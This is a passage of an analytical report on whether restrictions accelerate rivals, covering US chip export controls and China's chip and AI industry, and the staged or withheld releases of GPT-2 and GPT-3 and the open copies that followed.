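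The controls also delayed the spread of strong encryption somewhat. In 1996 a panel of the US National Research Council recommended that the government relax them gradually but not abolish them, partly so that intelligence agencies could adjust. For years, many people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their American browsers. When the government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, American companies still dominated the market for browsers and operating systems.

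The controls kept only American products from foreign buyers. Foreign programmers could still build strong encryption using published papers and an ordinary computer, so the controls gave them customers.

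## Chip export controls and China's domestic industry

Foreign programmers could get round the American encryption controls with published mathematics and an ordinary computer, but making an advanced AI chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars and machines that a handful of companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply. The chip controls cover those machines as well as the chips, so they give Chinese producers new customers but also make it harder to serve them.

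### What the controls cover

Developers train AI models on specialised processors, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each processor supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Factories make both with machines that print circuit patterns using light (lithography), carve the patterns out (etching) and lay down thin films of material (deposition). American export controls now restrict the processors, the memory and the machines.

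The controls began with individual companies. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, on its Entity List, and in December 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, according to the timeline in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list. In 2020 Washington also extended the Huawei rule to chips that foreign factories make with American tools, and Huawei lost its manufacturer, TSMC, as a result. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI processors, and of the machines for making them, to all of China. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own toolmakers the following year.

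Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best processor that exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so fell just within the limit. The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023 and added 13 more Chinese entities to the list (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory. A January 2025 rule set up licensing for data centres around the world (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*), but in May the department said it wouldn't enforce some of the new requirements.

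Since then Washington has loosened some controls and tightened others. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers. Under a rule issued in January, officials review each application case by case instead of presuming they will refuse it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need licences even for data centres outside China, a requirement in force since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026). On November 16, as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping, the department extended licensing to more countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026)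 reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences to buy the most advanced chips, because Chinese developers have been training models in data centres there.

### What Beijing already knew

The Chinese government already knew that chips mattered before the controls. SMEE, a Shanghai company that makes lithography machines, dates from 2002, and the government has run a research programme for chipmaking tools since about 2008. In September 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan. Its Made in China 2025 plan aimed to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips from domestic production by the end of 2025.

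ITIF's *China's semiconductor market grab undermines global innovation* (2021), from a Washington think tank critical of Chinese subsidies, found that Chinese companies received 86% of the below-market equity that governments supplied to chip firms between 2014 and 2018. It also projected that China would add 40% of the world's new chipmaking capacity over the decade. That projection came 20 months before the broad controls, so a boom in Chinese factory building after 2022 isn't evidence that the controls caused it.

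China's AI processors also predate the controls. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, started in 2016. Huawei unveiled its Ascend processor in October 2018, seven months before the US added the company to its Entity List. Testing the strong claim requires plans dated before the controls, and these show that the firms now replacing Nvidia were already trying to do so.

Beijing may still have spent more because of the controls. The government added about 204 billion yuan to the national chip fund in 2019, 47% more than in the first round, and 344 billion in 2024. If the third round had grown at the same rate as the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, some 44 billion ($6 billion) less than the actual amount. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the second came five months after the US put Huawei on its Entity List, so it may also have been a response to US restrictions.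 But the fund's growth shows no sharp break after October 2022.

Beijing might have drawn a narrower lesson from the controls, that the United States considered computing power decisive for AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said publicly that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, where it had previously been content to stay a few generations ahead. Less than eight weeks after the October controls, however, OpenAI released ChatGPT, from which governments and investors worldwide could draw much the same lesson. Nobody can now separate its influence from that of the controls.

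Chinese companies that bought chips and tools did learn something new from the controls, which was that their foreign supply was unreliable. For decades officials had pressed them to buy Chinese products, but they mostly preferred better foreign ones. The CSIS article by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argues that the controls added a motive that officials couldn't, the risk of being cut off. This differs from an existence proof, because the buyers already knew that foreign chips were good.

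### Toolmakers find customers

The best evidence of acceleration is in chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls, despite state support since 2014. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and is now 40% in etching and deposition. Naura, one of these toolmakers, reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on one of SMIC's production lines.

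Some of that growth came from a booming market. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put China's spending on chipmaking machines at about $28 billion in 2022 and $50 billion in 2024. If domestic toolmakers' share was 15% in 2022 and 25% in 2024, their sales tripled from about $4 billion to $12.5 billion. At a constant 15% share, they would have sold $7.5 billion in 2024, so roughly $5 billion of the growth came from taking market share from foreign companies. The controls also raised foreign toolmakers' sales, which grew from about $24 billion to $37.5 billion, partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next ban.

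Estimating the effect of the controls requires judging how much the industry would have grown without them. The Made in China 2025 plan had set a 30% target for equipment years earlier, and toolmakers beat it by only five points in 2025. But in 2021 they were far below the target, and their share jumped soon after foreign supply became uncertain. That timing fits the substitution effect better than steady progress under the plan.

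Chips show a smaller effect. Chips made in China were about 30% of domestic consumption in 2025, less than half the target. An outside forecast is a better baseline. In May 2022 the research firm IC Insights predicted that factories in China would make about 21% of the chips the country used in 2026, up from 17% in 2021. China seems to have passed that forecast by nine percentage points a year early, though the two estimates may not count the same things. The United States had already restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC by May 2022, so the comparison covers only what happened after the later controls.

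Most of the gains are in older kinds of chip, which the controls restrict least. Chinese capacity for these grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world's total. One mechanism is "design-out", the term lawyers and analysts use when Chinese buyers remove American parts from their products and factories. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 CSIS paper summarised in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), warns that this weakens the controls over time and cuts the revenue that pays for American research. American toolmakers have told CSIS that their Chinese sales, though rising, are well below what they would have been without design-out. These companies lose money from the controls, so they have an interest in making this claim.

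### Ascend and its rivals

Before the controls, Nvidia had nearly all of China's market for advanced AI processors. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in October 2025 that its share had fallen from 95% to zero. The research firm TrendForce, cited by CSIS, projected that domestic companies would hold half the market in 2026. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, gives a projection of about 60% for Huawei alone by the end of the year. The two projections are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things, and Hart's is the weaker source. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu of Huawei said this autumn that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, although the company conceded that Nvidia's share is difficult to establish.

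Export controls have accelerated China's chip industry only if they have raised local firms' output. Market share is a misleading measure because local firms' share also rises when foreign firms sell less. Suppose Nvidia sells a million processors in China and local firms sell 200,000, or 17% of the total. If a ban cuts Nvidia's sales to 200,000 and local firms make no more than before, their share jumps to 50%, though China has 800,000 fewer processors.

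China's output of AI chips has risen from a low base. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E processors, and at least nine Chinese companies have passed 10,000 shipments or orders. Biren, a start-up founded in 2019, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, up nearly 2,000% from about $9 million a year earlier. The controls first hurt Biren and then helped it. The company planned to have TSMC make its chips but lost that option after the October 2022 controls. It then had almost no sales for years, until Chinese technology companies began to shift their orders to local suppliers.

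Huawei's numbers are larger and harder to pin down. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, though he had a reason to give a low figure. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chip in 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved up the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that supply can't keep up with demand. The admission is stronger evidence than the roadmap because it was against the company's interest.

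Some of these chips also rely on foreign parts. Gregory Allen of CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for a company acting as Huawei's front. When the analysis firm TechInsights took Ascend processors apart, it found TSMC dies and memory from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. An unknown part of Huawei's growth therefore came from leaks and stockpiles, and counting it as domestic progress overstates what the controls provoked. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei is now developing its own memory, but its processors still trail Nvidia's best.

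Hart estimates that the Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design. In one low-precision number format that developers use for this work, its throughput is about a seventh of that of Nvidia's newer B300.

### Stuck at seven nanometres

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometres. The figures are now more like brand names than measurements, but smaller ones mean denser and more efficient chips. Comparing the dates when TSMC and SMIC reached the same generation gives a rough estimate of how long SMIC takes to catch up.

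| Generation | TSMC in volume production | SMIC chips in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | about 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | about 3 years |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025 | about 5 years |

SMIC was catching up until 2021 and has since fallen further behind. The 7 nm date comes from TechInsights, which found SMIC's chips in a bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC had been selling chips made with this process for two years when one appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023, so the process predates the October 2022 controls that many commentators thought it was a response to. TechInsights also examined the 2025 chips and judged them less dense than true 5 nm ones, so the last gap in the table is a minimum.

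The gap is widening because China lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns in a single pass. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it ship any to China. TSMC's first 7 nm chips didn't need EUV, so SMIC could copy the approach with older machines. Going further without EUV means printing each layer several times. Each extra pass adds cost and a chance of error, which lowers the yield, the proportion of chips that work. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei's yield on its best AI processors had reached about 40%, up from 20% a year before. At 40%, a factory uses two and a half times as much silicon for each working chip as it would with no defects.

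CSIS also cites official figures showing that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, and links the fall to the controls. The controls took effect in October, so they can explain at most the drop in the last three months of the year. China's pandemic lockdowns and a worldwide slump in demand for phones and computers are more likely causes.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, partly from components of older ASML equipment. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Reuters described the prototype as the result of a six-year effort, which puts the start at around 2019, when the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China.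 This makes it one of the few Chinese projects whose timing fits a response to a specific denial. TSMC has used EUV in mass production since 2019. If the Chinese machine works in 2030, the denial will have delayed China's use of the most important chipmaking tool by about a decade, minus the time its chipmakers would have needed to master bought machines.

### DeepSeek's chips

The controls were meant to limit China's AI, which counts of factories and machines don't measure. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, became the main evidence for both sides of the debate in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American reasoning models of the time. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published that month by the Brookings Institution, argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power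 more efficiently.

DeepSeek's engineers responded to the controls as the case of rare earths suggested they would. The company trained V3, the model on which R1 is built, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 export rules. Its programmers wrote unusually low-level code to work around the slow connections between the chips, and stored many numbers in a format that takes half the usual space. The final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

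But using fewer chips more efficiently speeds up a laboratory only if the gain exceeds the loss. A laboratory that loses three quarters of its chips and learns to get twice as much from each of the rest has half the effective computing power it had before. If it publishes the method, as DeepSeek did, competitors that kept all their chips can double their own effective computing power. Scarcity can therefore speed up the invention of a technique and still leave the inventor further behind. The Brookings argument supports the strong claim only if DeepSeek found techniques that it wouldn't have looked for with more chips and that abundant chips couldn't match.

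DeepSeek's own statements suggest that export controls have slowed it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. In the December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. Companies seldom volunteer such weaknesses, so this is good evidence of delay. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had also tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors, but persistent technical problems forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training and use Ascend for running the finished model.

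The H800s also show how slowly a restriction works. Nvidia could sell them legally until October 2023, so a model that appeared at the end of 2024 reflected rules from two years earlier. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, made this point in a January 2025 essay and argued that the effects of the tighter rules would appear later.

Estimates of total computing power suggest that China is short of it. Epoch AI, a research group, compiled a list of AI supercomputers in 2025 in which the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. The list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and probably left out secretive owners. Chinese companies also rent processors abroad and buy smuggled ones, so China's developers can use more computing power than the country has within its borders.

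### Beijing turns down the H200

When Washington began to allow H200 sales to China, it came close to testing whether export controls had only cut off supply. If they had, Chinese buyers should have gone back to Nvidia when sales resumed. The buyers wanted to, but their government largely stopped them.

By May 2026 the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The same month, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models, according to The Information. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and it wanted companies to run their finished models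 on Chinese processors. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved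 AI chips to China* (2026).

The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion buys only about 90,000 H200s at an assumed $27,000 each. Either most of the Hong Kong stock came from other sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. The evidence of Beijing's reluctance doesn't depend on the exact number, since the companies that received chips got only a tiny part of what they could have bought.

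Chinese companies paid heavily for that policy. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. After four years of controls and much official encouragement, the largest Chinese buyers still preferred American processors to any they could get at home. The controls have changed the government's willingness to allow imports much more than the companies' preferences.

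There is a good but incomplete case that the American controls led Beijing to limit chip imports. Between 2019 and 2022 China let its companies buy Nvidia's best processors freely, so the limits are a change in policy. One commenter quoted by CSIS argued that, after the American sanctions, "escaping this chokehold is more important in the long run" than temporary advances. But Beijing was already moving to replace foreign technology in other fields. In September 2022, a month before the broad controls, it secretly ordered state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. In 2024 it told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks, also by 2027.

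The episode also makes it harder to measure how much export controls are delaying Chinese AI in 2026, because some of the shortage Chinese developers face comes from their own government, which is giving up computing power now to keep customers for Huawei. The closest parallel among the older embargoes is Napoleon's blockade, which was also costly for French buyers.

### What happened to the companies on the list

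Economists have mostly studied the Entity List because it names companies, so they can compare listed companies with similar unlisted ones, as the library researchers did with banned books. Their results conflict on both spending and invention.

*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* examines manufacturers traded on China's stock exchanges and finds that being placed on the U.S. Entity List raised a company's research intensity by 16.58% the following year. Government subsidies, changes in inventory and a greater willingness to take risks drove the increase, which was larger in state-owned companies. Innovation output hardly improved, and may have fallen. Research intensity is usually research spending divided by sales, so it can rise because sales fall. A company that lost 14% of its sales and kept its research spending the same would show almost the same increase.

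Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025) matched sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones from 2015 to 2022 and found that sanctions raised neither research spending nor research intensity. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, published in a minor journal, covers 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the list significantly increased both research spending and patent applications, mainly among companies with strong competitors and high costs.

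Patent applications are a poor guide to invention in China, where local governments long paid companies to file them, so studies that also look at quality are more informative. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, finds that listing companies reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. Sanctions on a field of technology also reduced patenting by Chinese companies with American collaborators, and by American companies with Chinese ones. By contrast, CEPA's *US-China tech controls face problematic diagnosis* cites research that found Chinese technology companies produced more high-quality innovations under earlier controls, from 2007 to 2019. Those controls left most foreign chips and tools on sale, which may be why companies could adapt.

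Washington also lists companies that are growing fast or doing something it fears, and their research budgets might have risen anyway. A listing can also benefit other companies, such as a supplier that replaces an American component or a competitor that stays off the list. If a study includes such companies in its comparison group, it will make the listing look worse for Chinese innovation as a whole than it was. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, deal with this by tracking suppliers and competitors separately and dividing each group into state-owned and private companies.

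Studies of whole fields avoid some of these problems. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares restricted technologies with others and finds that American applications for patents in China fell by 12 to 40%. Applications by Chinese companies at home didn't change significantly. Their applications abroad fell, which the paper attributes to a weaker incentive to invent for a smaller American market. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) uses shared scientific phrases to link 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million research papers, and reports that China depends less and less on American science. This method covers far more inventions than the usual one, which studies only the 1% of Chinese patents that are also on file in the United States. However, it measures reliance on scientific papers, which the chip controls didn't restrict.

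Overall, these studies don't support the idea that sanctions made the sanctioned companies more inventive. The evidence that the companies spent more is mixed, and the better evidence on results points to no change or a loss. Several of the studies use data that stop in 2022, when the controls on AI processors and chipmaking tools had barely begun, so they can't show much about the effects of those controls.

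### The quarrel over time

Shivakumar and his co-authors accept that the controls have made it hard for China's chipmakers to get past 7 nm and that the shortage of processors slowed the country's work on large AI models. But they think any advantage may prove temporary, because the controls finally brought Chinese customers and suppliers together. Defenders of the controls reply that localisation was already under way and that China would have pursued it faster with free access to ASML's and Applied Materials' machines.

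The evidence favours critics who say the controls accelerated China's chip equipment industry, and defenders who say they slowed its progress in leading-edge chips and AI. Chinese toolmakers tripled their sales in two years after long stagnation, a change too abrupt for the earlier trend to explain. But the controls haven't brought SMIC closer to TSMC, and three years in, DeepSeek was still blaming a lack of computing power.

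The gap could also close because the leader slows down. CEPA stresses that American companies that lose Chinese customers have less to spend on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compared 30 chip companies in the United States and allied countries. The companies affected by the 2022 controls raised research spending by 68% over two years, while the others raised it by 27%. The affected companies were the ones selling to AI data centres, and growth in that market more than made up for any lost Chinese sales, so the comparison can't show what they would have spent with Chinese sales as well. It does show that the controls haven't left them short of money for research. Schumacher also leaves open whether Chinese buyers are dropping American suppliers because of the controls or because of policies that Beijing was pursuing anyway.

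The remaining disagreement is about how long the delay needs to last. Until China has working EUV machines, its AI developers will have less computing power each year than they would without the controls. People who expect the most important advances in AI before 2030 will accept a stronger Chinese tool industry afterwards, while people who expect a contest lasting decades will object that the controls gain a few years' delay but create a permanent competitor. By 2026 the controls had also become less effective as a threat, since a government that keeps 600,000 American processors waiting in Hong Kong has less to fear from losing the next shipment.

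## Language models held back from 2019 to 2024

The chip controls deny China machines it can't yet build, but competitors can usually build their own version of a withheld language model, because researchers publish most of the methods and cloud companies rent out the computers. It is therefore no surprise when competitors catch up, and the useful questions are whether they did so sooner than they otherwise would have and what prompted them. Between 2019 and 2024, developers variously withheld a model's weights, public access to it, the text of its reasoning, or any news that it existed.

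### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in coherent paragraphs. It released the smallest of four versions and withheld the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest over the next nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

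| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What other groups had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Nothing comparable in public |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Several were training similar models |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-size copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Three had released models of about the full size |

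The August entry comes from OpenAI, which had spoken to the groups privately. OpenAI took the result as a sign that laboratories could coordinate, though with difficulty.

The announcement did attract people who hoped to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage. Those involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing, and it was evaluating its own decision. Still, the publicity seems to have led would-be abusers to discuss misuse but make little effort to carry it out.

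### Two students and a myth

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane reports Leahy's explanation that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth" and that putting something off limits makes it more enticing to a hacker. This is the most direct testimony from the period that a restriction, and not just the research behind it, made somebody start work. But Leahy also thought that the mystique would have put off established researchers.

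His other main reason was free computing. Google gave him access to its cloud processors through a programme for researchers. They proved too weak, and he had more or less given up when Google offered him a much larger machine. He estimated that the computing was worth about $43,000 and that the project took him about 200 hours.

The copy was poor. Developers often measure a language model by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* reports perplexities of 43.8 for his model and 18.7 for GPT-2 on one standard collection of text, and 202.3 and 36.5 on another. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

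Leahy decided not to release his model, though he didn't cite its weakness as the reason. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, explained the possible misuses to him, but Leahy still meant to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself hardly mattered, but that it did matter whether the field would get used to letting a cautious laboratory take its time. Leahy agreed at once and didn't want to become famous for breaking that norm.

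Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did publish a full-size copy of GPT-2 on August 22, days after OpenAI had reported that none was public. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to build on the model, and that large language models were the best available defence against the text such models generate. They also wanted to show that OpenAI's delay depended on a false assumption, because if two students with no experience in language modelling could copy GPT-2, many other people could too.

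The students estimated that training their copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again supplied. According to Shevlane's interviews, they used about $500,000 worth of computing on ten models, of which the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could do it for under $10,000 by letting one training run take more than a month. The copy scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests, but better than the second largest. The students had adapted the code of Grover, a fake-news generator whose developers had followed OpenAI in withholding their largest model but had published its training software.

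Google had a commercial reason to be generous. It makes its own AI processors, and programmers have to write training code for large models with particular hardware in mind, so anyone who built on a copy of GPT-2 that used Google's processors would find it easier to keep renting them. In August 2019 Nvidia, the rival chipmaker, published its own code for training models of this kind and demonstrated it on a model with 8.3 billion parameters. The companies supporting the copying therefore gained from it regardless of how OpenAI released GPT-2.

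The copies are weak evidence that restrictions speed rivals up. The restriction caused the copying, since nobody would have spent $50,000 to copy a model they could download, but open release would have given everyone the full model in February. Cohen complained in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of limited use for something so easy to copy, though she saw value in the precedent. The restriction may have had a more lasting effect on Leahy, who had never trained a model of this type before and went on to help start the best-known project to copy GPT-3.

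### Companies that followed OpenAI's lead

OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 also spread to other companies, an effect that none of the race models describes. Hugging Face trained its own version and promised in May 2019 not to release a larger one until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, did the same, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk. Nvidia published its code but not its 8.3-billion-parameter model, and an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Over the next year Google and Microsoft also withheld language models, and Facebook withheld a poker-playing system that could have helped people cheat online.

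OpenAI's staff had an incentive to take credit for other companies' decisions to withhold models, and some of those companies would have kept their models private anyway. But several cited OpenAI's policy as their reason at the time. The policy limited only publication, since the companies still trained the models.

Not every developer held back. In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. The company's list of forbidden uses had no legal force. Grover's developers released their largest model the same month, saying that similar ones were already public. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, and estimates that four to seven months passed before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a model comparable to the full GPT-2.

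OpenAI released the full version in November, mainly to complete the experiment, even though larger models were already public. Volunteers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the half-size version, so withholding it longer would have achieved little. Solaiman and colleagues also accepted that OpenAI could not keep the full model secret after describing it and releasing smaller versions, because determined people could rebuild it.

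### GPT-3 and the dull paper

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it on May 28, 2020, but did not release the weights. This time it tried to avoid attention. An employee told Shevlane that the company had held back the finished model for months, partly because of worries about hastening very advanced AI, and then published "just a really big, dull paper". OpenAI published no blog post and gave little prominence to examples of the model's writing. The employee recalled the wait as nerve-racking, because another laboratory might have published first.

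The approach worked for about six weeks. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their eventual peak until July 11, then jumped to 36% and peaked in the week of July 19. By then OpenAI had begun letting selected customers use the model through an API, and these customers were posting the results on Twitter. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from mid-July and found that their number rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. In December, Dale (2020) wrote in *GPT-3* that the model had drawn far more interest than a technical advance in language processing normally does.

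The GPT-3 paper already included the model's test scores and a description of how it worked, and OpenAI withheld the weights throughout, so neither the paper's contents nor the withholding explains when interest surged. People became excited when they saw what others were doing with the model. A restriction that gives a few enthusiastic customers access can therefore attract much more attention than one that gives nobody access, even if both protect the weights equally well. OpenAI's researchers wanted the paper to attract little attention, but its commercial staff needed customers.

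### How Cottier estimated the speed-up

In nine case studies for Rethink Priorities, including one on GPT-3, Ben Cottier ranked publicity first among the accelerating factors, donated computing second and free software for training third. He relied on published papers, trends in computing and conversations with a few people in the field. He estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected and sped up work at Google and DeepMind by about six months, and both estimates are often cited.

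For the first figure, Cottier estimated when a model would have been trained with as much computation as GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, if earlier trends had continued. He drew five trend lines through data on earlier AI systems. The line for language models reached GPT-3's level in October 2021, 17 months after the paper. The others gave 9 to 75 months, depending on the systems and years they covered, and his weighted average was about 25 months.

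But a trend line describes a typical project, and the biggest language models commonly used ten times as much computation as the trend. Cottier therefore also estimated, by eye, when the language trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation, and got late July 2020, only two months after the paper. His third estimate came from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought that GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early. He weighted the three estimates by how much he trusted them.

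| Basis | Months earlier than expected | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trend lines for typical systems | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Language trend, adjusted for the biggest projects | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Total | | 100% | 10.9 |

The answer depends heavily on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgement. If the first two weights were swapped, GPT-3 would have been more than 15 months early. Using the second method alone, it would have been only two months early and hardly a surprise.

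Cottier's 90% interval, 5 to 17 months, is also too narrow. He gave each of the three answers a margin of ten months either way, which is the standard deviation of the trend results after he dropped the 75-month outlier. A margin of one standard deviation normally covers about 68% of cases, not 90%. He then combined the three answers as if their errors were independent, which shrank the margin to about six months. But the first two answers use the same data, as he acknowledges. If all three errors moved together, the interval would run from about 1 month to 21, even without widening each margin to cover 90% of cases.

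The six-month figure depends even more on judgement. Cottier reduced the 11 months because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018, and because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. But Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to work DeepMind had already begun. No other developer announced a comparable model for a year, though that was more than enough time to build one, which suggests that most of those projects began after GPT-3 appeared. Cottier widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans.

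He also couldn't tell whether the push came from the paper, the July excitement or inside knowledge that reached DeepMind before either. None of these is the decision to withhold the weights, so the six-month figure, if correct, is the effect of publicizing GPT-3 instead of keeping quiet about it. The effect would have been much the same if OpenAI had released the weights too.

DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year after training it, which makes it a rough example of silence. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published it nine months sooner, and that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner. He thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

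### EleutherAI and the open copies

In July 2020 Leahy and several other volunteers started EleutherAI, a loose research group that met in an online chat room, to build an open copy of GPT-3. He had come to think that outsiders needed to examine such models because later ones might be dangerous. He told Shevlane that copying GPT-2 had taken little more than plugging the parts together. GPT-3 was too big to fit on one processor, so the group had to split it across many machines. This was a serious engineering problem, but five to ten good engineers could solve it.

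EleutherAI never got enough processors to make a full copy of GPT-3. Google's free programme had supplied enough for GPT-2 but couldn't supply nearly enough for GPT-3, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered to buy processors and let EleutherAI train on them for free. In exchange, the volunteers would work out what hardware customers needed for such models. But there was a worldwide chip shortage, and in April 2021 CoreWeave was still waiting for hundreds of the processors it had ordered. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters that summer and one with 20 billion, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, in February 2022.

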